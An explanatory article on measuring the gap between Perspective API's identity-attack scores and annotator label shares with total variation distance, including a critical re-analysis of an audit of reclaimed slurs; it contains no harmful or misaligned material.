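# Using total variation distance to compare a classifier with groups of human annotators

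## Classifier scores, human label shares and the meaning of in-group

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Content moderation researchers can use it to compare a classifier, a program that scores texts for a property such as hatefulness, with a group of people who have judged the same texts. The comparison is harder but more informative when the group disagrees, as people often do over slurs that a community has reclaimed.

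In an invented example, a short post contains the n-word, apparently as a greeting between friends. Six Black annotators read the post and assume its writer is also Black. They are asked whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, and two say yes. A classifier gives the post a score of 0.80.

The classifier scores the post 0.80, while two of the six annotators would remove it and four would leave it up. A platform that removes everything scored above 0.5 would take the post down, contrary to the majority. Comparing only these decisions would give the same result if all six annotators wanted the post left up, or if the score were 0.51. Total variation distance also measures the size of the disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the score and the share of annotators who say yes, which here is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. By this measure, a score agrees with a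 group when it equals that share. The best possible score for this post is therefore 0.33, which describes how divided the six annotators are without favoring either side.

### Annotators and their disagreements

An annotator is a person who labels texts, here with a yes or a no. Many papers use "rater" instead, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) uses the two words interchangeably. A text's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each possible label. With only two labels, the share who said yes is enough to describe it.

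Machine-learning projects typically discard that number. They take a majority vote and treat the winning label as the truth. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, grant that pooling judgments works where the truth is clear, because the few annotators who disagree with a nearly unanimous label were probably inattentive. They think this assumption may fail for hate speech, because the same text may truly offend some people and not others. The people a text targets may also be a small part of the annotator pool, in which case they are outvoted even when they agree with one another. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the classifier discussed below, has used majority votes itself, but conceded in the text of its Kaggle competition on the severity of toxic comments that the practice "discards meaningful information".

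In the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. This figure uses a broad definition of disagreement, which includes differences over whether participants would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

A split among raters may or may not mean that someone made a mistake. If carelessness were the only cause, labels should not differ systematically between groups of people, but they do. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. All raters had passed a screening test, and each comment received five ratings from each pool. The control pool's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.942 times those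 of the African American pool. These differences are small but statistically significant. On individual comments the pools differed in both directions, so the overall rates understate the disagreement.

Researchers who find such patterns disagree about how to handle them. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) examined Wikipedia comments labelled by both native and non-native speakers of English. Native speakers labelled 16.9% of the comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as bias, and they built a statistical model to remove it and recover one true label per comment. Fleisig and colleagues argue instead that when a statement may demean a group, its members are usually well placed to judge the harm, so their disagreement with the majority is a reason to doubt the majority's judgment.

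The meaning of the share of annotators who say yes depends on the question they answered. "Does this comment contain a threat?" may have a correct answer that some people miss. "Would you want a moderation system to report this?" asks for a preference, and people can differ after careful thought. For a preference question, the classifier should predict the share who say yes. That share will still include some slips and misreadings, which can't be distinguished from sincere differences using the share alone.

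### Reclaimed slurs and three senses of "in-group"

A reclaimed slur is a word that has historically been used against a group but that members of the group now use among themselves without hostility. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), an audit of one classifier on such words, distinguishes two kinds of reclamation, following the philosopher Robin Jeshion. In pride reclamation, the word expresses dignity in belonging to the group and becomes an acceptable name for it, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a general name for the group, as with the n-word among Black speakers.

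Slurs are reclaimed at different rates. Chance and colleagues describe the b-word, historically aimed at women, as thoroughly mainstream. It appears in restaurant names and on lip balm, and people of every gender use it, both warmly and as an insult. The n-word remains taboo in professional and social life, and non-Black people have lost jobs for saying it. The f-word, aimed at gay men and used by some LGBTQ people for themselves, passed as ordinary banter in the entertainment of the early 2000s but lost that acceptance in the following decade. Each of the three words can be an attack or an endearment, and readers usually decide which by asking who wrote it.

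"In-group" can describe the person who rates a text, the person who wrote it, or the person the raters think wrote it. Membership also depends on the slur. For example, a white gay man belongs to the in-group for the f-word but to the out-group for the n-word. The rater and the author can each be in-group or out-group, which gives four combinations.

| | Author belongs to the targeted community | Author does not belong |
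|---|---|---|
| Rater belongs | Members judge a fellow member's use of the word | Members judge an outsider's use of the word |
| Rater does not belong | Outsiders judge a member's use of the word | Outsiders judge another outsider's use of the word |

The columns can stand for facts or suppositions about the writer. A post copied from a social network often comes without reliable information about its writer, so a researcher may ask annotators to imagine one. In the invented case, the six annotators supposed that the writer was Black. If they reread the same post supposing that the writer is not Black, and five of the six now say that it should be reported, the share who would report it rises from 0.33 to 0.83. The gap to the classifier's 0.80 shrinks from 0.47 to 0.03, although the annotators and the text are the same. Such answers record the annotators' views about who may say a word.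 Their reactions to an actual stranger, with a profile picture and a posting history, could be different.

Specialists also mix up these senses. Goyal and colleagues say that an experiment by Maarten Sap and others primed annotators to think as if they belonged to particular ethnic groups. Fleisig and colleagues say that Sap's 2019 experiment told annotators that a text was in African American English or that its author was probably Black, which varies the author's supposed identity rather than the rater's. Chance and colleagues recruited only members of the communities concerned and varied only the supposed author, yet the caption of their main chart refers to "in-group and out-group annotators". Read literally, the caption implies a second group of annotators, which the study did not have.

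### Perspective API and its scores

The classifier in that audit is Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. For example, a newspaper's comment system can send a reader's comment to Perspective API and receive scores between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times. They also found 241 research papers that use or study it.

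Each score refers to an attribute. The best known is toxicity, which covers rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. "Identity attack" is narrower and is the closest the service has to a hate-speech score. Jigsaw defines it as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared the two attributes on a set of hate-speech test cases and found identity attack more accurate for every target group. It is still a proxy, because a person may see an attack on someone's identity in a post and not want a machine to report it. A gap between the score and the annotators' answers can therefore come partly from a difference between the questions.

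In developer documentation that a user quoted in a GitHub discussion, Jigsaw described a score as the probability that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. A toxicity score of 0.8 thus means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Comparing scores with label shares requires this interpretation.

The way the models are trained gives some support to reading a score as the share of raters who would say yes. Three to ten people rated each comment in a training set that Jigsaw released, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. In Jigsaw's explanatory notes, which the software project ModsysML keeps a copy of, a comment that six of ten raters tagged as toxic gets the training label 0.6. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained the model's scoring output with cross-entropy loss.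 For a label y and a score p, that loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). It is smallest when p = y, so training pushes scores towards the shares of raters who said yes.

Hartmann and colleagues still reject reading a Perspective score as the share of people who would call a text toxic. If the scores were calibrated to match observed frequencies, an average of 70% of people would call texts scored 0.7 toxic. They argue that the scores match neither the prevalence of toxic speech, nor its severity, nor the agreement among annotators, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Real comment sections are rarely so balanced. Suppose that one comment in four is toxic. A score of 0.80 on the balanced set means odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply these by the comment section's odds of 1 to 3, which gives 4 to 3, or a probability of 0.57.

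For the invented post, this correction would reverse the result. A score of 0.57 is 0.24 from the annotators' share when they suppose the writer is Black and 0.26 from their share when they suppose the writer is an outsider, so the insider supposition fits slightly better. If scores are too high across the board, the comparison will always favour whichever raters, or whichever supposition, produce more yes answers. It is uncertain how inflated the real scores are. Hartmann and colleagues argue from Jigsaw's technical notes and the known behaviour of classifiers in general, and the training procedure works in the opposite direction. Chance and colleagues state that they assume calibration.

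Even a perfectly calibrated score would not show who the "eight people in ten" are. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document the demographics of these crowd workers, so nobody outside the company can say how many Black raters labelled the training comments containing the n-word.

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw promises to keep Perspective active until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. It stopped taking new usage requests after February, so in early December only existing users can still obtain scores. Scores for the same text could also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version and the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A distance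 between Perspective and a group of people therefore applies only to the date on which somebody collected the scores. After the shutdown nobody will be able to collect them again, although Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets.

In every version its developers have described, the model's only input is the text. Lees and colleagues feed it a sequence of bytes, with no field for the writer, the addressee or the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues consider this a main reason the service over-flags reclaimed slurs. A post gets the same score whether a Black teenager wrote it to a friend or a stranger wrote it to hurt him. When the human share changes from 0.33 to 0.83 depending on the supposed author, no single score can match both. The gaps between the score and the two shares must add up to at least 0.50, and a better text-only model could divide that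 total differently but not reduce it below 0.50.

Because the classifier's scores stay fixed while the human label shares vary, researchers can make two kinds of comparison. They can collect labels for the same texts from several groups of raters and find out whose judgments the classifier fits best, which compares the rows of the table above. They can also ask one group to suppose that one author wrote the texts, and then another, and find out which supposition brings the group's answers closer to the scores. Chance and colleagues took the second approach, which compares the columns.

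## How total variation distance works

Total variation distance is defined for any number of labels. When the only labels are yes and no, it is the gap between the classifier's score and the share of annotators who said yes. The measure's properties follow from the general definition, and one of them limits what we can learn by comparing two supposed authors.

### Two definitions of one number

Suppose a platform can leave a post up, add a warning, or remove it. In a large group of people, 62% would leave the post up, 25% would add a warning, and 13% would remove it. A model assigns these three options probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, and 0.05.

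Mathematicians usually define total variation distance as the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, where an event is any set of outcomes. For example, the event "the platform takes some action" covers both the warning and the removal. The people's probability for this event is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38 and the model's is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, a gap of 0.18. With three labels, there are eight possible events. The event with no outcomes and the event with all three always have a gap of zero. The table shows the other six.

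| Event | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Warn | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Remove | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Leave up or warn | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Leave up or remove | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Warn or remove | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The largest gap is 0.18. It appears twice because an event and its opposite always have the same gap.

The other definition is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each label: (0.18 + 0.10 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.18. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give both definitions and recommend this one for computing. With ten labels it takes ten subtractions, whereas a search through events would have to cover 1,024 of them.

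The definitions agree because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. If the model's probabilities are higher than the people's for some labels, they must be lower by the same total for the rest. Here the model's probability is 0.18 higher for "leave up" and 0.10 and 0.08 lower for the other two labels. Adding all the absolute differences counts the same 0.18 twice, so we halve the sum. The event with the largest gap contains exactly the labels for which the model's probability is higher. Removing one of these labels would shrink the gap, as would adding a label for which the model's probability is lower.

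Some authors skip the halving. *Processus aléatoires et applications*, a set of French lecture notes from 2024, defines total variation as twice the largest gap, so values range from 0 to 2 and the distance in the example would be 0.36. Distances from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

The distance can also be explained with random draws. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation in its work on annotators who disagree. We can draw one label at random from the people's distribution and one from the model's, and arrange the two draws so that they match as often as possible. Both can be "leave up" with probability 0.62, "warn" with probability 0.15 and "remove" with probability 0.05, so they match with probability 0.82. The total variation distance is the probability that they differ,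 0.18.

Labels drawn independently from the annotators and the classifier disagree more often than the total variation distance. In the invented example of the post containing the n-word, two of six annotators would report it and the classifier's score is 0.80. If we pick one annotator at random and separately draw a classifier label that is "report" 80% of the time, the two disagree with probability 0.33 × 0.20 + 0.67 × 0.80 = 0.60, although the distance is only 0.47. Even if the classifier's score matched the annotators at 0.33, the labels would disagree 44% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore treat the observed rate of disagreement between individual labels as only an upper limit on the distance.

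### Properties

Total variation distance is symmetric, so comparing the classifier with the annotators gives the same result as the reverse. It is 0 only when the two distributions are identical and 1 only when they have no label in common, such as when every annotator says yes and the classifier's score is 0. Baan and colleagues note that its unit is probability. A distance of 0.18 means the two distributions are 18 percentage points apart on the event where they differ most.

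Total variation distance is defined even when a label has probability zero, because it is calculated from the differences between probabilities. Small groups of annotators are often unanimous, which makes the share for the other label exactly 0. Some other distances divide by these shares or take their logarithms, and can then become infinite.

*The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Compression* (2014), a paper on information theory, lists a property of total variation distance that is useful when each label has a numerical value, such as the time it takes to handle a post. The average values under two distributions can differ by at most the distance between the distributions times the range of the values. Suppose a moderator spends no time on a post that stays up, 5 minutes on a warning and 10 minutes on a removal. The range is 10 minutes, so at a distance of 0.18 the averages can differ by at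 most 1.8 minutes per post. The actual averages are 2.55 minutes for the people's answers and 1.25 minutes for the model's, a difference of 1.3 minutes.

The distance does not depend on how serious each label is. If a model matches people except that it moves 0.10 of the probability from "leave up" to "warn", the distance is 0.10. It is still 0.10 if the model moves that probability to "remove", even though most users would mind a removal more than a warning. This problem does not arise with only two labels.

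The triangle inequality is the most important property for comparing a classifier with groups of raters. It means that the distance from P to Q is never more than the distance from P to S plus the distance from S to Q, for any third distribution S. For ordinary numbers, |a − c| is at most |a − b| + |b − c|. Applying this to the probabilities of each label, adding up the results and halving proves the inequality for distributions. If a classifier is 0.10 away from one group of raters, and that group is 0.15 away from a second group, then the classifier is at least 0.05 and at most 0.25 away from the second group.

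### Two labels and the average over texts

Suppose the only labels are yes and no. Let p be the share of annotators who say yes and q the classifier's score for yes. The probabilities of no are then 1 − p and 1 − q, so the difference on each label is |p − q|. The total variation distance is half the sum of these two differences, which is also |p − q|.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) likewise treats each human label as a random draw that comes out yes with probability p, and asks a model to predict p. It assumes that the annotators represent the wider population of annotators. The paper also uses the variance p(1 − p), which measures how divided people are. The variance is 0.16 both when 20% say yes and when 80% do, so a model could match the variance exactly and still be wrong about which side is larger. The total variation distance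 in that case would be 0.60.

A single text is rarely of interest, so researchers combine many. Baan and colleagues compute the distance for each text separately, under the name "DistCE". Chance and colleagues average it over texts and call the result average total variation, or ATV:

ATV = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n

Here n is the number of texts. Statisticians call this quantity the mean absolute error. Suppose the annotators' shares for three posts are 2/6, 5/6 and 0, and the classifier's scores are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.10. The distances are 0.467, 0.067 and 0.10, and the ATV is 0.21. More than two thirds of the total comes from the first post, which the average does not show. An ATV of 0.20 could mean that the classifier is off by 0.20 on every text, or that it is exactly right on four texts out of five and as wrong as possible on the fifth.

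The subtraction only makes sense if q is a probability of yes. Google's *commentanalyzer api*, a machine-readable definition of the interface to Perspective API, lists several types of score. It describes probability scores as lying between 0 and 1 and indicating the "level of confidence in the attribute label". Percentile scores also lie between 0 and 1, but they give a text's rank within a test dataset, so a text at 0.90 outranks 90% of the test texts. Subtracting a percentile from an annotator share would produce a number that looks plausible but is not a distance between two label distributions. Probability scores are the right type to use, but confidence in a label need not equal the share of people who would choose it. ATV therefore relies on the calibration assumption that Hartmann and colleagues dispute.

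ATV, an average of total variation distances, is itself a total variation distance, which follows from a general result that Venkatesh and colleagues prove. We can pick a text at random from the collection and then draw a label for it from either the annotators' distribution or the classifier's. Each method gives a probability to every pair of a text and a label. Each text has weight 1/n under both methods, so it contributes 1/n times its own distance to the total. The total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs therefore equals the ATV, so ATV has all the properties above, including the triangle inequality.

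The same result shows that an ATV depends on the collection of texts as well as on the classifier and the group of people. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a "gating effect", in which strong disagreement between two labelers about some inputs affects the distance only to the extent that those inputs occur. Suppose the distance between a classifier and a group of people is 0.05 on posts without slurs and 0.50 on posts with them. If one post in ten contains a slur, the ATV is 0.095. If half of them do, it is 0.275, although neither the classifier nor the people have changed. ATVs from differently selected collections are therefore hard to compare, but ATVs for the same texts don't have this problem.

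### Average distance and pooled distance

Researchers could instead average across all the texts first and then compare the overall rates. This gives the pooled distance, which can be very different from the ATV. Suppose the share of annotators who apply a label is 0.2 for one text and 0.8 for another, and the classifier's scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The classifier differs from the annotators by 0.6 on each text, so the ATV is 0.6. The annotators' average share and the classifier's average score are both 0.5, so the pooled distance is 0.

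The pooled distance can never be larger than the ATV. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Compression* gives the general rule that dropping one member of each pair never increases the distance between two distributions over pairs. Here each pair is a text and a label, and pooling drops the text, which leaves less information for telling the annotators and the classifier apart. The pooled distance equals the ATV only if the classifier does not score some texts too high and others too low.

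Pooling suits some purposes, such as forecasting how many reports a platform's users will file next month. That forecast depends on the overall rate, which the classifier in the example would predict perfectly. But it would be useless for moderation, because it would remove the post that most people accept and keep the one that most people would report. Decisions about individual posts require the average of the individual distances.

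### The signed difference

Taking absolute values stops errors from canceling, but it also hides whether a classifier's scores are too high or too low. Suppose annotators split evenly on every post. One classifier scores every post 0.80 and another scores every post 0.20. Both have an ATV of 0.30, but with a removal threshold of 0.5, a platform would remove every post if it used the first classifier and none if it used the second.

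The signed difference, p − q, shows the direction of the disagreement. Chance and colleagues calculate it as the human share minus the Perspective score, so a negative value means Perspective was harsher than the annotators. In the example, the signed difference is −0.30 for every post under the harsh classifier and +0.30 under the lenient one.

Averaging signed differences lets positive and negative differences cancel again. With two labels, the absolute value of this average equals the pooled distance. Together with the ATV, the average signed difference still shows whether errors lean in one direction. An ATV of 0.30 with an average signed difference of −0.30 means that the classifier never scored a text too low. The same ATV with an average signed difference of 0 means that errors in the two directions balanced out.

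Two of the posts that Chance and colleagues list among the largest discrepancies for the b-word show how signed differences can cancel out in real data. The annotators judged both posts as if the author belonged to the in-group. In one, the writer proudly applied the word to themselves, and Perspective scored the post far more harshly than the annotators did, for a signed difference of −0.55. The other was a political taunt that used the word for the people it mocked, and Perspective scored it far more leniently, for a signed difference of +0.54. The average distance for the pair is 0.545, but the average signed difference is −0.005, which on its own would suggest that Perspective and the annotators agreed almost perfectly.

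### Comparing two suppositions about the author

For each text, Chance and colleagues compared a single Perspective score, q, with two sets of answers. Let p_in be the share of annotators who would report the text when they suppose an in-group author, and p_out the share when they suppose an out-group author. The difference between the two distances is

gap = |p_in − q| − |p_out − q|

A positive gap means the score is closer to the answers people give about an outsider. Since q does not change, any gap must come from the change in people's answers, but the position of q determines the gap's sign and how much of that change it reflects.

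In the usual case, people are stricter with outsiders and p_out is larger than p_in. If q is above both shares, the distances are q − p_in and q − p_out. Subtracting the second from the first cancels q and leaves a gap of p_out − p_in. If q is below both shares, the distances are p_in − q and p_out − q, and the gap is −(p_out − p_in). If q is between the shares, the gap is 2q − p_in − p_out, which is zero when q is midway.

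Suppose one of six annotators would report a post if an insider had written it, and four of the six would report it if an outsider had. The table shows the gap for three possible scores.

| Score | Distance from the in-group answers (1/6) | Distance from the out-group answers (4/6) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.633 | 0.133 | +0.50 |
| 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.617 | −0.50 |

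The annotators' answers are the same in every row, but a researcher would conclude that the classifier fits the out-group supposition better at a score of 0.80, neither better at 0.417, and the in-group supposition better at 0.05. The signs reverse for any text on which people are stricter with an insider.

The formula also shows how much an inflated score can affect the gap. When the score is between the two shares, every increase of 0.01 in the score adds 0.02 to the gap. If the proper score for this post were 0.417 and poor calibration raised it to 0.50, the gap would go from 0 to 0.17 in favor of the out-group supposition. Once the score passes the higher share, further inflation doesn't change the gap, because both distances grow equally. For example, the gap is 0.50 at scores of both 0.70 and 0.99.

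The n-word results in the audit probably include many texts of this kind. Chance and colleagues report that Perspective scored none of the n-word texts below 0.40. If fewer than 40% of annotators would report one of these texts under either supposition, the score is above both shares, and the gap equals the change in the annotators' answers.

### The limit on the gap

The triangle inequality gives a limit that holds wherever q lies. The distance from p_in to q is at most the distance from p_in to p_out plus the distance from p_out to q. Moving the last term to the other side shows that the gap is at most |p_in − p_out|. Exchanging the roles of p_in and p_out shows that it is at least −|p_in − p_out|. Averaging over all texts gives

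|ATV_in − ATV_out| ≤ average of |p_in − p_out|

The difference between the two ATVs therefore cannot exceed how far people's answers shifted, on average, when the supposed author changed. If annotators ignored the supposed author, the two ATVs would be equal for every classifier. The same argument works with three or more labels because it uses only the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit. The distance between p_in and p_out is at most the sum of their distances from q, so the average movement is at most ATV_in + ATV_out. The two ATVs are therefore enough to bound the average movement from both sides, without the individual answers. For the n-word, Chance and colleagues report an ATV of 0.42 under the in-group supposition and 0.14 under the out-group supposition, so the annotators' shares must have moved by at least about 0.28 per text on average, and by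 at most about 0.56. This is strong evidence that the supposed author mattered to these annotators.

For the f-word, the ATVs are 0.31 and 0.30, which allow an average movement from about 0.01 to 0.61. The near-tie therefore does not show that the author's identity made no difference. Annotators may have moved very little, they may have moved a long way on texts whose scores lay near the midpoint, or the gaps may have been positive for some texts and negative for others. Telling these cases apart requires the shares for each text.

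### What a low out-group distance means

Chance and colleagues conclude from their ATVs that Perspective is "more calibrated to assume" an author from outside the community that reclaimed the slur. This is reasonable if it means that Perspective's scores are, overall, closer to what annotators say about outsiders, but ATV cannot establish that the model assumes anything about authors.

A program that ignores its input, and so has no representation of the text or its author, can produce the same pattern. Suppose that for four posts the shares of people who would report an outsider are 4/6, 5/6, 5/6 and 6/6, while the shares for an insider are 1/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A program that returns 0.83 for every text has an out-group ATV of 0.08 and an in-group ATV of 0.50. That is a lower out-group distance and a wider gap than Perspective's on the n-word. The out-group distance is low because people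 give high and fairly similar answers about outsiders, and 0.83 happens to be near them.

Perspective responds to the text but receives no information about the writer. The closest field in Google's definition of the interface is an optional identifier for the community that a client runs, which would let Google explore building models for particular communities. This identifier could distinguish between forums, but not between Black and white members of the same forum.

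A text-only model can still pick up clues about the writer from the words. In the b-word boast, for example, the writer claims the word as a self-description. Perspective still gave it a score of at least 0.55, since the signed difference was −0.55 and a share of annotators cannot be negative.

A low out-group ATV has several possible explanations. The people who rated Perspective's training comments may have imagined hostile outsiders when they saw a slur, so the model may have learned something close to an assumption about authors. The training data may instead have contained mostly hostile uses of the word, so that the word alone raises the score. Scores could also be too high in general, for the reasons Hartmann and colleagues give. Each of these would raise q, and ATV depends on the value of q, not on what caused it. To find out whether a classifier takes the author into account, a researcher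 would have to keep the post the same, change the information about its author, and see whether the score changes. ATV compares one fixed score with two sets of human answers, so it can detect only changes in the human answers.

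## An audit of Perspective API on reclaimed slurs

Chance and colleagues asked members of three communities to judge posts containing a slur aimed at their community, and compared their answers with Perspective API's identity attack scores. Most of the paper is about disagreement within each community, and one of its four research questions concerns the comparison with Perspective. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the answers annotators gave when supposing the poster was outside their community than when supposing the poster was a member. For the f-word they were barely closer, although the annotators' answers changed between the two suppositions by almost the same amount for both slurs.

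### Annotators, posts and questions

The researchers recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks of people who work in artificial intelligence. They wanted annotators with similar education and some knowledge of content moderation, and they don't claim that the results apply to anyone else. Between October 2024 and April 2025, 54 people filled in a screening survey. The researchers aimed for 15 annotators per slur, but only 21 people finished the task. Each of them received a $45 gift card.

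The paper gives two breakdowns of the 21 annotators. One passage lists six for the f-word, nine for the b-word and six for the n-word, but a later passage swaps the numbers for the f-word and the b-word. The first must be correct, because every annotator labelled 100 posts, and the appendix lists 900 answers to each question for the b-word and 600 for each of the other slurs.

Chance and colleagues cite a review of sample sizes in qualitative research to justify such small groups. That literature is about how many interviews it takes before new ones stop turning up new themes. It does not cover how precisely a sample of six people can estimate the share of a community that would report a post.

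The posts came from a collection of about 12,000 on X (formerly Twitter) and from existing hate-speech datasets, including the comments that Goyal and colleagues had given to their three rater pools. To choose 100 posts per slur, the researchers ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and kept posts that it rated either highly toxic or not toxic on its identity attack scale. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions, so it probably rates toxicity much as Perspective does. Posts with extreme Detoxify scores are therefore likely to have fairly extreme Perspective scores too. This means the audit measured distances on a collection with few borderline cases, and an ordinary sample of posts containing these slurs could give different distances.

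Each annotator answered seven questions about each post in a spreadsheet. The first five covered the type of reclamation, whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was directed at, the context, and an optional second context. The answers to the last two are the data for the distances. For these, annotators answered "Would you want a content moderation model to report this as hate speech?" twice, first supposing that the author was in-group and then that the author was out-group. They were instructed to rely on their own experience instead of speaking for their community.

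Each annotator answered both questions about the same post, so differences between annotators cannot explain a change in the answers. But the questions were adjacent and differed in only one word, which made the researchers' interest obvious. Some annotators may have distinguished more sharply between insiders and outsiders than they would have if they had judged the two cases separately.

All the annotators belonged to a community that the slur targets, so the audit fills only the top row of the earlier table of raters and authors. We can't use it to determine whether Perspective's ratings are closer to those of Black readers than to those of white readers.

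The meaning of "in-group" also varied somewhat between annotators. The screening survey asked people which communities had reclaimed their chosen word and told them to keep those communities in mind for the questions that followed. The later annotation instructions don't name a group either, so one b-word annotator could have pictured the insider as a woman and another as anyone who is queer.

### Average distances for the three slurs

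Chance and colleagues took each post's share as the number of yes answers divided by the number of annotators for that slur. Over 100 posts per slur, the ATVs were:

| Slur | In-group author | Out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude from the bottom row that Perspective is better calibrated to an outside author. They connect the n-word row with Black users' reports that platforms suppress their posts and that they censor themselves to avoid this. The b-word has the lowest in-group distance, which the researchers link to the word's wide acceptance in mainstream culture.

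The conclusion about all three slurs depends entirely on the n-word. Averaging only the f-word and the b-word gives a distance of about 0.25 for an in-group author and 0.26 for an out-group author, so the in-group supposition fits slightly better. Later in the paper, Chance and colleagues write that models "consistently favor" readings that treat authors as outsiders. Their table supports this for the n-word, shows almost a tie for the f-word, and shows the opposite for the b-word. With so few annotators per post, gaps of 0.01 and 0.04 could also be due to chance.

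### How far the annotators moved

The appendix lists how many yes and no answers each question received. Dividing the yes answers by all possible answers, as the researchers did for single posts, gives the average share of annotators who would report a post under each supposition.

| Slur | Would report an insider | Would report an outsider | Rise | In-group ATV minus out-group ATV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
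| f-word | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| b-word | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| n-word | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The annotators were stricter with outsiders for every slur, including the b-word, which Chance and colleagues treat as an exception when describing their scatter plots. In the counts, the increase for the b-word was about half as large as for the others. The f-word annotators' ratings changed nearly as much as the n-word annotators' ratings, but almost none of that change appears in the distances.

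The positions of the scores explain the difference, because a rise towards a score reduces distance and a rise away from it adds distance. The total rise is the sum of these two parts, and the gap between the ATVs is the first part minus the second. The part that reduces distance is therefore half the sum of the total rise and the gap, and the part that adds distance is half the difference between them.

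For the n-word, about 0.29 of the rise of 0.30 brought the annotators closer to Perspective, and 0.01 took them further away. This happens when scores are high enough that people can become much stricter without exceeding them. The minimum score of 0.40 that Chance and colleagues report for n-word posts cannot be quite right. One of the posts they list has a human share 0.67 above its score, and a share cannot exceed 1, so the score was at most 0.33. That post mixes English and Swahili, which may explain why Perspective treated it differently. Apart from such exceptions, most of the in-group answers seem to lie at or below Perspective's lowest scores.

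For the f-word, about 0.14 of the rise reduced the distance and 0.13 increased it. The two ATVs alone left open whether these annotators had ignored the supposed author, but the label counts rule that out. If every score had been midway between the two shares, both ATVs would have been about 0.14, half the rise, but they were more than twice as large. Assuming that people were rarely stricter with insiders, scores were on average about 0.17 outside the range between the two shares. Some posts must have scored well above both shares and others well below, so posts with scores closer to the share under one supposition offset those with scores closer to the share under the other.

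Choosing posts from the two ends of Detoxify's scale makes this sort of cancellation more likely. Cancellation would have affected the n-word less, because Perspective gave fairly high scores even to the n-word posts that Detoxify rated as harmless, if there were any. The paper doesn't report how many posts came from each end for each slur.

For the b-word, only 0.05 of the rise reduced the distance, while 0.09 increased it. Perspective's scores were often already at or below the in-group shares, so the annotators' stricter answers about outsiders moved the shares further above the scores. A simpler explanation than cultural acceptance for the b-word's low in-group distance is that Perspective scores many of these posts low and the annotators would not report most of them if an insider had written them.

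Low agreement among the annotators also qualifies the n-word result. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the two reporting questions, all but one of the alphas were between 0.17 and 0.25, far below the 0.80 that Chance and colleagues treat as high. The exception was −0.06, when the n-word annotators assumed the author was from the out-group, which means they agreed no better than chance about which posts to report.

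These annotators hardly agreed on which posts to report, so Perspective's out-group distance of 0.14 for the n-word, the lowest in the study, can't come from identifying the posts they jointly wanted reported. A negative alpha can arise when people follow blanket rules. If three of the six reported every post by an outsider and the other three reported none, each post would have a share of 0.50 and alpha would be about −0.20. Any classifier with scores near 0.50 would then have a small distance, regardless of what it had learned about the text. The real annotators were probably somewhere between following blanket rules and judging each post independently.

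A regression in the appendix estimates which posts led annotators to change their answer when the supposed author changed. Annotators were more likely to do so for uses they had labelled as pride reclamation than for uses they had labelled as not reclaimed, by 42 percentage points for the f-word, 17 for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. For the n-word, quotation mattered more than reclamation, as annotators were 56 points more likely to change their answer about a quoted slur than about one in a discussion of identity. Many of these estimates are marked as statistically significant in the appendix, but the results are described in the main text as not significant because of the small dataset, so they are best treated as suggestive.

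### Posts with the largest differences

To explain the distances, Chance and colleagues list the three posts with the largest signed differences for each slur and supposition. Negative values again mean that Perspective was harsher.

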